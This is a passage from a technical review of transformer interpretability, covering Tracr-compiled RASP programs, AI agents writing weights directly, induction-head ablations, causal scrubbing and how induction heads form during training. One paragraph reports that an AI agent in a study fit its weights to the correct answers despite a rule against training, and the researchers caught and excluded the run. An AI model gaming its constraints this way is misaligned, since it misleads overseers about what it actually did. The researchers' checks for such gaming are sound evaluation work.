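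In the fourth step, Tracr assigns the blocks to layers. It uses the longest chain of operations leading to each block to place that block after everything it depends on, then combines blocks that can run in parallel. The result is correct but sometimes has more layers than necessary.

The fifth step assembles the blocks into a model and gives each s-op its own subspace of the residual stream. Up to this point, Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension has a name. The sixth step converts the Craft model into ordinary weight matrices. It merges the heads and MLPs that share a layer and sizes the model to fit. It also splits each QK matrix into query and key matrices, and each OV matrix into value and output matrices.

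Of the 14 dimensions in the example's stream, six are for tokens ("a", "b", "c", "x", the start token and a padding token), five are for positions and one contains the constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The model has two attention layers and two MLPs, but the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. They are there only because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention. The program's variables take these values:

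| Variable | Layer that adds it | start | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | First MLP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | Second attention layer | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Most of the weights are zero. The active head's QK matrix has 14 × 14 = 196 entries, of which 16 are nonzero, one for each of the 15 pairs of positions that meet the condition and one for the start token. The OV matrix has one nonzero entry, which copies `is_x` into `frac_prevs`. In a trained model, nearly every entry of both matrices would be nonzero.

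### Induction as a two-step program

The induction circuit also fits in a short RASP program. With `k` and `q` standing for a key and a query, and causal attention, it is

```
prev_token = aggregate(select(indices, indices, q == k + 1), tokens)
induction  = aggregate(select(prev_token, tokens, ==), tokens)
```

The first line is the previous-token head and the second is the induction head. For the input A B C A, `prev_token` is [none, A, B, C]. The final A matches the A stored at the second position, so the program outputs B.

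The library of example programs that DeepMind (2022) published with Tracr has no induction program, but its `shift_by` function with an offset of 1 does the same as the first line. Tracr's rules also determine what the compiled model would look like. For a vocabulary of A, B and C and a maximum length of four, the stream would have 16 dimensions: five for tokens, four for positions, one for the constant, three for `prev_token` and three for the output. Both MLPs would be empty, and the two heads would have these weights:

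| Head | QK matrix | OV matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 100 between each position and the one before it; 50 for the start token | Copies `tokens` into `prev_token` |
| Induction head | 100 between each token and the same token in `prev_token`; 50 for the start token | Copies `tokens` into the output |

This is almost the same as the ideal circuit read from two-layer models, with the `tokens` and `prev_token` subspaces in place of the blocks $c$ and $p$. The K-composition score for the two heads is about 0.55, compared with 0.58 in the earlier worked example, and the Q- and V-composition scores are 0 in both.

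One difference is that the match score is 100 instead of 8, so a single match gets all but about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ of the attention, even in a context of 2,048 tokens.

Lindner and colleagues added the start token for practical reasons, but they point out that trained models sometimes use one in the same way, as the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model did.

The compiled circuit does not scale well. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 2,048 tokens, its residual stream would need about 152,000 dimensions, because `tokens`, `prev_token` and the output would each take up 50,000. The residual streams in Elhage and colleagues' models had 768 dimensions. The RASP program works at any length, but the compiled model cannot represent positions beyond a fixed maximum because its previous-token head uses a table of absolute positions.

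### Several matches at once

In the sequence A B A C A, the final A matches two earlier As, so RASP would average the tokens that followed them, B and C. These are symbols, and their average may not stand for anything. A compiled induction head would add 0.5 to the output dimensions for both B and C, which doesn't produce a valid one-hot vector. Lindner and colleagues allow a head to copy categorical values only if it never attends to more than one token, so the two-line program is valid only when the current token has appeared at most once before. Whether the program breaks this rule depends on its input. According to the documentation for DeepMind's released code, the compiler can't detect every unsupported feature in advance, so some cause silent errors.

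Splitting the prediction between B and C might be exactly right for a language model, but RASP can't express this because its programs return a definite value rather than a set of probabilities.

If the correct answer is the token after the most recent A, a program can get it by numbering each token's occurrences.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token and occurrence | A1 | B1 | A2 | C1 | A3 |
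| Stored predecessor | none | A1 | B1 | A2 | C1 |

The fifth token is the third A, so it should match only position 4, whose predecessor is the second A, and the output is C. This version takes three attention steps instead of two: one to count, one to copy from the previous position and one to find the match. It also needs a dimension for every combination of token and count, which is about 100 million dimensions for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 2,048.

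RASP's selectors either select a position or don't, so they can't express a preference for nearby positions, as a trained head could. Because of this limit, Weiss and colleagues had to extend the language for one of their bracket-matching tasks with an operation that selects the best match, which softmax attention can do naturally.

### What Tracr cannot compile

Tracr supports only part of the RASP language. Queries and keys must be categorical, and a selector can depend on only one variable for the queries and one for the keys. In RASP itself, programs can combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not".

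Attention handles "and" more easily than "or". Suppose one position meets two conditions and another meets only one. Adding the two QK matrices gives the positions scores of 2 and 1. This works for "and", because a start token with a score of 1.5 takes attention from any position that meets only one condition. For "or", both positions should get equal attention, but after Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, the position that meets both conditions gets $e^{100}$ times as much as the other. Lindner and colleagues proved that, apart from some special cases, no QK matrix can compute "or" when the two conditions use separate variables.

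A programmer can avoid the problem by first using an MLP to combine the variables into pairs, but the number of dimensions then grows with the product of their sizes. Sometimes another solution needs fewer dimensions. Weiss and colleagues' sorting program used a combined selector to break ties between equal numbers. The Tracr version instead adds a small multiple of each number's position to the number itself, so there are no ties to break. With these changes, Lindner and colleagues could write compilable programs for every task in the RASP paper.

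Compiled models also differ from ordinary language models in ways that a programmer can't fix. They have no layer normalisation, which would rescale any number that Tracr stores as a value along one dimension. Each dimension of the residual stream has a known meaning, so an interpretability tool could do well just by looking at individual dimensions. Rotating the stream would make this harder without changing the outputs, and Lindner and colleagues experimented with compressing compiled models into fewer dimensions. They still regard tests on compiled models as a minimum standard for interpretability tools, not as full validation.

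No one is likely to compile a full language model, because Tracr can only compile what a person can write as a program. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a good language model or translation system in RASP, since no one can write one in any other programming language either.

### Weights written by AI agents

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents, rather than people, write code that sets a Transformer's weights directly, without RASP. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5. Each started with a file that defined a small GPT-style Transformer and an empty function for setting its weights. They could change the architecture but could not train the model or compute answers outside the network. After each attempt, the agent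 learned how many of 200 visible examples the model got right and revised the code. A run lasted 30 to 50 attempts.

The 13 algorithmic tasks included five-digit multiplication, sorting, converting dates to a standard format and finding the smallest prime factor of a number. Opus 5.5 attempted each task twice, and all 26 runs produced a model that answered 2,000 hidden examples without error. Sonnet and Haiku each did so in 25 of 26 runs.

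The differences in size were much larger. Opus typically reached 99% on the visible examples within the first tenth of its attempts and spent the rest making the model smaller. For Opus, the smallest model in each run that got every visible example right had a median of 166 parameters, compared with 41,600 for Sonnet and 100,000 for Haiku.

The agents mostly translated known algorithms. For the greatest common divisor, one Opus model repeatedly replaced a pair of numbers $(A, B)$ with $(|A-B|, \min(A, B))$, which leaves their greatest common divisor unchanged. Starting from 84 and 36, the pairs are

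$$(84,36) \to (48,36) \to (12,36) \to (24,12) \to (12,12) \to (0,12) \to (12,0),$$

and the answer is 12. One step takes three ReLU neurons, and the model applies the same block 1,000 times. That is just enough for the slowest pair of three-digit inputs, 999 and 1.

The multiplication model used attention in a way that RASP does not allow. To multiply a number with digits $a_0$ to $a_4$ by a single digit $b$, one of its heads gives digit $a_i$ a score of $\log(b \cdot 10^{4-i})$. It also attends to a position that contributes nothing but has an enormous score. That position dominates the softmax, so dividing by the total is nearly the same as dividing by a constant $S$. The head's output is then

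$$\sum_i \frac{b\cdot 10^{4-i}}{S}\,a_i = \frac{b\,A}{S},$$

where $A$ is the whole five-digit number. For $A = 12345$ and $b = 6$, this is $74070/S$, and multiplying by $S$ recovers the product. An attention head normally computes an average, but this one computes a sum. Because $S$ is about $10^{17}$, the model works only with 64-bit numbers and fails with 32-bit ones.

Other models differed even more from a standard Transformer. The best word-reversal model replaced the softmax with a hard choice of the highest-scoring position. The best model for prime factors used a cosine-based activation function, with one neuron for each of the 65 primes up to 316. These models show what a flexible Transformer-like design can compute, but ordinary training of a standard architecture could not produce the same weights.

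Mehta and colleagues checked whether the agents had secretly trained the models by altering the task data and rerunning the code that set the weights. For Opus, the weights stayed the same in 1,303 of 1,334 attempts, and they couldn't run the check on the other 31. One Sonnet run fit its weights to the correct answers on a language task, and the researchers excluded it.

They also tested whether a short explanation captured how each model worked. Opus described its best model for each task in at most 200 words, and a new session rebuilt the model from the description. All the rebuilt algorithmic models were fully accurate, but so were models built without any description, so size is better evidence than accuracy. Models rebuilt from a description had 1.74 times as many parameters as the original on average, while those built without one had 2,043 times as many.

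Opus's models did less well on language tasks. On three of four tasks they were clearly better than always giving the most common answer, but not on recognizing paraphrases. They scored 87.3% on sorting questions into six types. The best model for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative used 1,515 handwritten word patterns and a rule that reversed positive words after a negation. The models had around 190,000 parameters and made crude mistakes, such as missing a keyword or choosing the wrong noun. Mehta and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the lack of a known algorithm for these tasks, and add that current agents recombine familiar methods rather than invent new ones.

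### What a construction proves

A working set of weights proves that a Transformer of a certain size can solve a task. Proving that a smaller one can't requires a separate argument, such as Sanford and colleagues' theorem about one-layer models. The weights also don't show that training would find the same solution.

Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for eight tasks and trained Transformers with the numbers of layers and heads that the programs required. On seven of the tasks, the best of four models was more than 99.5% accurate, so the programs gave a good idea of what size would be enough. For some tasks, that size was also close to the minimum. With one layer fewer, average accuracy at reversing a sequence fell from 99.9% to 23.1%.

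Sorting was different because one-layer models still averaged 99.0%, or 99.9% with twice as many heads, even though the program needed two layers. The models seemed to have learned another method that takes advantage of the small alphabet. A single head can measure how often each token occurs in the input, and the model can then compute from those counts which token belongs at each position.

Even when a transformer is the right size to run a program, training may produce a different solution. One of the tasks was to count, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. Transformers trained only on the correct outputs reached 99.58% accuracy, but their attention patterns did not match those of the RASP program. Weiss and colleagues then trained a model of the same size with an added penalty for attention patterns that differed from the program's. This model reached 99.9%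 accuracy with attention patterns that closely resembled the program's, so the architecture could run the program.

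## Interventions on trained induction heads

Researchers have changed activations inside trained models to test how much the models rely on their induction heads, and how much of the heads' behaviour the two-step induction program doesn't account for. The weights of small language models contain something close to this program, but reading the weights doesn't answer either question.

### Removing the heads

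Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. They could not read the circuit from the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token it attends to. More than one algorithm fits this definition, and in GPT-2 they saw evidence of the one that uses position embeddings and Q-composition.

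"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. After an early stage of training, the difference was about 0.4 in every model with at least two layers, whatever its size, so the correct token's probability was typically about 1.5 times as high at the later position.

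Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations. The small models had one to six layers with 12 heads per layer, and some had no MLPs. The researchers removed one head at a time and kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed, so each ablation measured only the effect of the information that head moved.

In the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score. Those heads helped the model predict tokens without using the context, so removing them made the context more useful for prediction.

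Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Removing a head can shift an MLP's input enough to disrupt its neurons even if the head had no real role in the behaviour. Redundancy can also hide a head's importance. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their six larger models, which had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters, because the cost of testing every head grows faster than the size of the model. They graded their evidence as follows:

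| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, most of the evidence came from the timing of changes during training. Olsson and colleagues also found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that met the definition of an induction head but did more than copy. One attended to the corresponding word when the model translated between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. From the colon, about 65% of its attention went to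 earlier lines of the right category. These examples suggest that induction heads can match similar but not identical items, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

Later ablations on larger models had mixed results. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), replacing the outputs of each model's five strongest induction heads with their averages removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's gain from repetition in random text. The lowest figure was for GPT-2 large, which has 720 heads. A small effect doesn't show that the five heads were unused in the intact model, because backup heads in later layers may have compensated for their loss, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes.

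### Function-vector heads

In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, in which a model does a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, up:", a model should answer "down". An induction head that only copies can't produce this answer, because "down" doesn't appear in the prompt.

Another explanation of few-shot learning is that models use function vectors, which represent the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding the vector for antonyms to a model's activations can make the model produce antonyms without useful examples. Function-vector heads are the attention heads whose outputs make up these vectors.

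Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score heads for induction, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token an induction head would attend to. For the function-vector score, they averaged each head's output over correct prompts for a task, inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much it raised the probability of the correct answer.

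The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function-vector score. An experiment that removes many induction heads will therefore probably remove some function-vector heads too.

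Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing the top induction heads while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, and vice versa. They replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of a model's heads with their averages, then tested the model on 19 language tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten worked examples per prompt. They chose the function-vector heads using 26 other tasks.

Without the control, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. With the control, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy substantially even when the top induction heads stayed in place. Removing either kind of head had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

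The results differed for the change in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads damaged this measure more than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than removing random heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applied the same control to a standard model, a model that gained layers during training, and a model that reused its layers. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the standard one did, so the relative importance of the two types of head depends on architecture as well as size.

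Olsson and colleagues' claim therefore holds up best in small attention-only models and on their own measure, where they had the strongest evidence. In larger models, induction heads contribute to the prediction of later tokens, but no ablation has shown that they account for most of it. The claim does not extend to few-shot learning, which Olsson and colleagues deliberately did not use as their measure.

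Induction may still help models learn to do few-shot tasks. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head made the reverse change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps heads learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads do both jobs, but this fits poorly with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads with low induction scores. Function-vector heads may not all do the same thing. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) uses interventions on individual heads to divide them into "writers" and "cancellers".

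### Testing the two-step mechanism

An ablation can show that a head matters without showing how it works. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a more specific test on two-layer attention-only models. Redwood researchers replaced a head's attention scores with those of an idealised head and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablation this avoided. An ideal previous-token head avoided 99% of the increase. An idealised induction head, which attended only to exact matches and the first token, avoided about 65%. Letting it match two preceding tokens as well as one avoided another 10%.

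Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a stricter method. Researchers first state a hypothesis about which parts of a model compute which quantities and which parts don't matter. They then replace activations with their values on other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference.

For example, the hypothesis might be that a component only checks whether the first of three numbers is greater than 3. Both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) pass this check, so the component's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. If the hypothesis is that a component is irrelevant, its activation can come from any input. The algorithm works back from the output, makes all the permitted replacements together and measures the model's performance. If performance falls, the hypothesis has left out something that the model uses.

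Passing the test supports a hypothesis less strongly than failing counts against it. A vague hypothesis permits few replacements and so passes easily. Redwood Research also notes that the test can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis, since it only checks whether inputs that should be equivalent under the hypothesis are interchangeable.

*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies causal scrubbing to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers identified two induction heads and one previous-token head from their attention patterns. They measured the model's loss on ordinary web text, but only after tokens for which induction generally improves on bigram statistics. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received another random text as input. A hypothesis's score is the percentage of this 0.053 increase that the model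 avoids when scrubbed according to that hypothesis.

The simple hypothesis had three parts, corresponding to the ideal circuit:

- The induction heads' queries depend only on the embedding of the current token.
- Their keys depend only on what the previous-token head copies from one position back.
- Their values depend only on the embedding of the attended token.

Tested separately, these parts recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the loss, but together they recovered only 35%, which leaves the loss at about 0.194. A compiled version of the two-line induction program would recover 100%, because the weights on every other path are zero.

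The researchers then revised the hypothesis in steps.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-step circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unaltered | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
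| 4. Treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first change accounts for first-layer heads that often attend to the current token. These heads alter the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads seem to have adapted to this. The second change allows for longer matches. For instance, when "Dursley" is split into "D", "urs" and "ley", matching both "D" and "urs" is a better reason to predict "ley" than matching "urs" alone. This fits with Elhage and colleagues' corrected analysis, in which two induction heads also depended on a first-layer head that attended to the last several tokens.

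The third hypothesis recovered the most loss but explained less, because it left the previous-token head and three other heads unaltered. The three other heads often attended to every copy of the current word. For example, at one occurrence of "Democratic", a head attended to all the occurrences so far. In the first layer, identical tokens have nearly identical values, so attending to several copies has about the same effect as attending to the current one. The fourth hypothesis therefore replaces the three heads with a simple rule, which lowers the recovered loss by five percentage points.

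The fifth deals with irregular behaviour in the previous-token head. In "I've", the model's tokenizer split the curly apostrophe into two tokens, and the head skipped them to attend from "ve" to "I". The head also behaved differently after "a" or "an", and when the current token was "to" or a full stop. Sorting positions into typical and atypical brought the total to 89%.

The two-step circuit is therefore the main part of a longer description, at least for these two heads. Much of what it misses concerns the queries, which are the simplest part of the ideal circuit. The percentage recovered also depends on which tokens are included, and is lower when all of them are.

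### Exact copying in a narrow model

A trained model also has fewer dimensions than the ideal circuit needs. B's position has to store both B and a copy of A, along with anything else the model computes there. The induction head then copies B through its value vectors, which have only 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so their codes in these vectors must overlap.

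For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose the head encodes each token as a random direction in 64 dimensions. Two of these directions typically have a cosine of about 0.125 in magnitude, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. But among 50,000 tokens, the one closest to B has a cosine of about 0.5 with it, so copying B also raises that unrelated token's logit by about half as much. At a copying strength of 15, the ideal circuit gives B a probability of 98%, and the overlap reduces this to about 92%. Raising the strength to 20 increases it to above 99%, even with the overlap.

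Limited width therefore makes copying inexact but not impossible. Matching A is easier because the head only has to distinguish it from other tokens in the context, not the whole vocabulary. A model can also make errors less harmful by giving similar codes to tokens with similar meanings. Scherlis reported something like this in Redwood Research's models, where the induction head's OV matrix copied tokens with some fuzzy matching between related ones.

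### Partial matches and smoothing

Inexact matching can also improve predictions. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, using sequences where the probabilities for the next token depend on the previous $k$ tokens. Each sequence has its own probabilities, which the model has to estimate from the sequence so far. A program could count what followed earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens, but most combinations are rare in a short sequence, and any token that hasn't yet followed the current combination would get a probability of zero.

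Older statistical language models dealt with this by smoothing their estimates. One approach, interpolation, mixes predictions from longer and shorter contexts. Another adds a small constant, called a pseudo-count, to the count for every possible next token.

D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer attention-only Transformer can do both. In the first layer, $k$ heads copy the tokens at distances 1 to $k$. In the second layer, a single head compares the current context with every earlier one. If each matching token counts equally, the probability of token $m$ is

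$$P(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/V + \sum_{s:\,x_s=m} e^{\beta c_s}}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_s e^{\beta c_s}}.$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $s$ runs over the positions so far that have $k$ tokens before them. The count $c_s$ is the number of those $k$ tokens that match, place by place, the last $k$ tokens of the sequence. Each match multiplies the position's weight by $e^\beta$. The beginning-of-sequence token has weight $e^\kappa$, which the head divides equally among all possible next tokens. Without this token, both terms containing $\kappa$ disappear.

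Take the sequence A B C D B D A B, with a vocabulary of four letters and $k = 2$. The current context is A B. With $e^\beta = 4$, the second-layer head weights the candidates like this:

| Candidate next token | C | D | B | D | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens before it | A B | B C | C D | D B | B D | D A |
| Agreements with A B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | 16 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

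The weights add up to 24, of which C has 16 and D has 5. If the beginning-of-sequence token has a weight of 8, it adds 2 to each letter. The predictions are then:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact two-token match | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial matches | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Exact match with pseudo-counts | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Partial matches with pseudo-counts | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

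All four methods favour C, but if the next token is D, the exact-match program has an infinite loss, while partial matching has a loss of 1.57. The two-line RASP program for induction, which matches only one token, would find two earlier Bs and average the C and D that followed them.

The formula approaches exact matching as $\beta$ grows, provided there is at least one exact match. Tracr's models are close to this limit because they give each match a score of 100. Their start token gets almost no weight unless nothing matches, whereas here its weight affects every prediction.

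D'Angelo and colleagues then trained two-layer Transformers on sequences with five possible tokens and $k = 2$. In one version of the task, each two-token context had its own next-token probabilities, unrelated to those of other contexts. Adding a pseudo-count is optimal in this version, and models with a beginning-of-sequence token came close to this method by attending to that token and to exact matches. Models without the token spread their attention over partial matches.

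In the other version, contexts that ended in the same token tended to have similar continuations, so partial matches were informative. Trained models used partial matches even when they had a beginning-of-sequence token, and predicted better than was possible with any fixed pseudo-count. They gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to a match on the one before it. A hand-built model with two trainable numbers, one for each match, performed as well as the fully trained ones. Standard Transformers with MLPs and layer normalisation learned the same two-stage circuit.

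These were small models trained on artificial data, so the formula may not describe induction heads in language models. But it shows that a trained head can differ from the exact-match program and still follow a compact rule. RASP's all-or-nothing selectors can't express this rule directly.

### Looking for induction in replacement heads

These experiments mostly treat the attention head as the natural unit, but a model might spread one operation over several heads or combine several operations in one head. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with the superposition of features. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes preliminary attempts at Anthropic to separate such operations.

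Jermyn and colleagues first trained a replacement layer with many more heads to reproduce the output of a model's attention layer. A penalty favoured heads with simple QK and OV matrices. In theory, this would put unrelated skip-trigrams in separate heads but keep induction in one head that could match and copy many tokens. Some replacement heads did carry out specific skip-trigrams, and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. They thought this was most likely because they had not optimised the training well, so the failure doesn't show that induction can't be isolated.

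They had more success when they kept the original attention patterns and learned which combination of heads moved each feature. In an 18-layer model, the features for induction relied mainly on heads already known to perform it. Restricting every feature to a single head typically required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. These results support attention superposition in general, though induction seems more concentrated in particular heads than many other operations.

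He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, built a working replacement layer. For Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model, they replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which only 64 could be active at each token. They found separate induction heads for "you", for last names and for Italian text. The one for "you" corresponded almost equally to two heads in the original model, both of which performed induction. They traced its attention mainly to matches between features for the current token and features for the token before an earlier "you", as in the ideal circuit. The heads are this specialised partly because of the method. Each replacement head can add to the residual stream along only one direction, so it could not copy arbitrary tokens even if the original head did.

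Anthropic's method keeps the original attention patterns, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does, which for induction is the matching step. To study this, Jermyn and colleagues tried to break attention scores down into pairs of query and key features. Roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect, however many they allowed. Some matched surnames, others matched syllables in words beginning with C or K, and others matched words for directions. The simplest version, with one direction for each query and key feature, could not reproduce the original attention patterns accurately without using too many features at once.

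## Training experiments: when and why induction heads form

Interventions on trained models show what a circuit does, but not why training produced it or whether another run would produce the same one. To study those questions, researchers have tracked models during training and changed the architecture, the data or parts of the network along the way.

### The phase change

In the language models that Olsson and colleagues trained, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. For the large models, this was only 1–2% of the way through. Over the same stretch, the models' in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. The loss curve, which otherwise flattened smoothly, had a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues call this transition the phase change. The exceptions were the one-layer models, which had no bump, no induction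 heads and little in-context learning.

The loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, so a visible bump implies a widespread change in the model's predictions. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, most of the changes were at repeated tokens. The model became much better at predicting the last token of a repeated " The Dursleys", but worse at predicting " Potter" in the first " Mrs Potter". " Dursley" had followed " Mrs" both times before, so the two-line induction program would make the same mistake.

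This timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings that could explain the bump, and some small models trained on different data also had a bump. But the other models all saw the same text in the same order, and some other mechanism could have formed at the same time.

They therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. In the "smeared key" design, each head $h$ has one extra trainable number, $\alpha^h$, which mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before:

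$$k^h_j \;\to\; s\,k^h_j + (1-s)\,k^h_{j-1}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha^h}}.$$

In the sequence A B … A, the key at B's position now contains part of A's key. The query at the final A can match it directly, so the head can copy B without a previous-token head, and a single layer is enough for induction.

If a lack of induction heads was holding back in-context learning, smeared keys should let one-layer models develop it and might let deeper models develop it sooner. Both happened, which is good evidence about small models because the change removed the specific obstacle that one-layer models face. Olsson and colleagues are more cautious about large models, where other mechanisms may contribute to in-context learning and the mechanism behind it could change later in training.

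### Data that favour induction over memorisation

A model can often predict the next token either from the context or from associations stored in its weights. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, studied how these two strategies compete. Each input contained eight labelled items, each followed by its label, and then a target item whose label the network had to predict. The items were noisy examples of a fixed set of classes, and each class had one of 32 labels. Usually at least one of the eight items came from the target's class, so the network could find the label in the context or memorise the label of every class.

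Reddy trained a network with two single-head attention layers followed by a three-layer MLP. He tested whether it could use the context by giving it new classes with randomly assigned labels, and tested what it had memorised by giving it sequences in which the target's class was unlikely to appear.

The network relied more on the context and memorised less when there were more classes, more variation within each class, or more examples of the same class in a sequence. But when a class's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, roughly as with words in a language, the network memorised the common classes and used the context for rare ones. Reddy suggests that the two strategies develop at different rates until the loss is close to zero, after which training does little to improve either.

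In-context accuracy rose slowly at first and then jumped. During the slow phase, the network learned to pick one of the labels in the context, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The attention patterns of the previous-token head and the induction head appeared only when accuracy jumped.

To test whether the slow phase was necessary, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a formula that had three trainable numbers. They set how strongly each token attended to the one before it, how strongly the target matched the stored predecessors, and how strongly the target attended to labels in general. This model made the same jump even with the third number fixed at zero, so the induction head can form without a general preference for labels. Reddy attributes the jump to the circuit's nested operations, which the model learns in sequence.

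### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested which operations cause the jump in accuracy by fixing some of them in advance. They trained two-layer attention-only models on sequences with two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, which the model had to label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them did not help. Accuracy stayed at about 50% while the model guessed between the two labels, then rose to 99.99%.

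All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. The strongest could reach 98% accuracy on its own, but the other seven did about as well without it. Singh and colleagues also trained the model with only one second-layer head active from the start. Whichever head they chose, the model still learned the task almost perfectly, so the extra heads were not necessary, but they made learning faster.

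To explain the jump, Singh and colleagues used a toy model that learns a product of three vectors. A version with single numbers shows the idea. Suppose training has to make the product $abc$ equal 1, with the loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Under gradient descent with very small steps, $a$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc).$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01, because $b$ and $c$ are both small. The numbers take about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5, and the loss falls by only 23% in that time. They reach 0.9 in the next 1.4 units, when the loss is 93% below its starting value. If $b$ and $c$ are fixed at 1 from the start, the plateau disappears. The rate becomes $1-a$, the loss falls exponentially, and $a$ reaches 0.9 in 2.2 units.

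Singh and colleagues did the equivalent in the Transformer by clamping activations, which means holding them at the values a working circuit would produce, while the rest of the model trained. These experiments used only the strongest induction head.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
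| The previous-token attention pattern | Everything else | A similar plateau and drop |
| The whole previous-token operation | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The previous-token operation and matching | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token operation and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| The previous-token operation and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential fall |

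Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes mainly from three parts that have to develop together: the previous-token operation, the matching of queries to keys, and copying. When they increased the number of labels, copying took much longer to learn and matching did not, although researchers had often assumed that copying was easy to learn. Increasing the number of character classes slowed matching instead of copying. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models, though they tested this only on the synthetic task.

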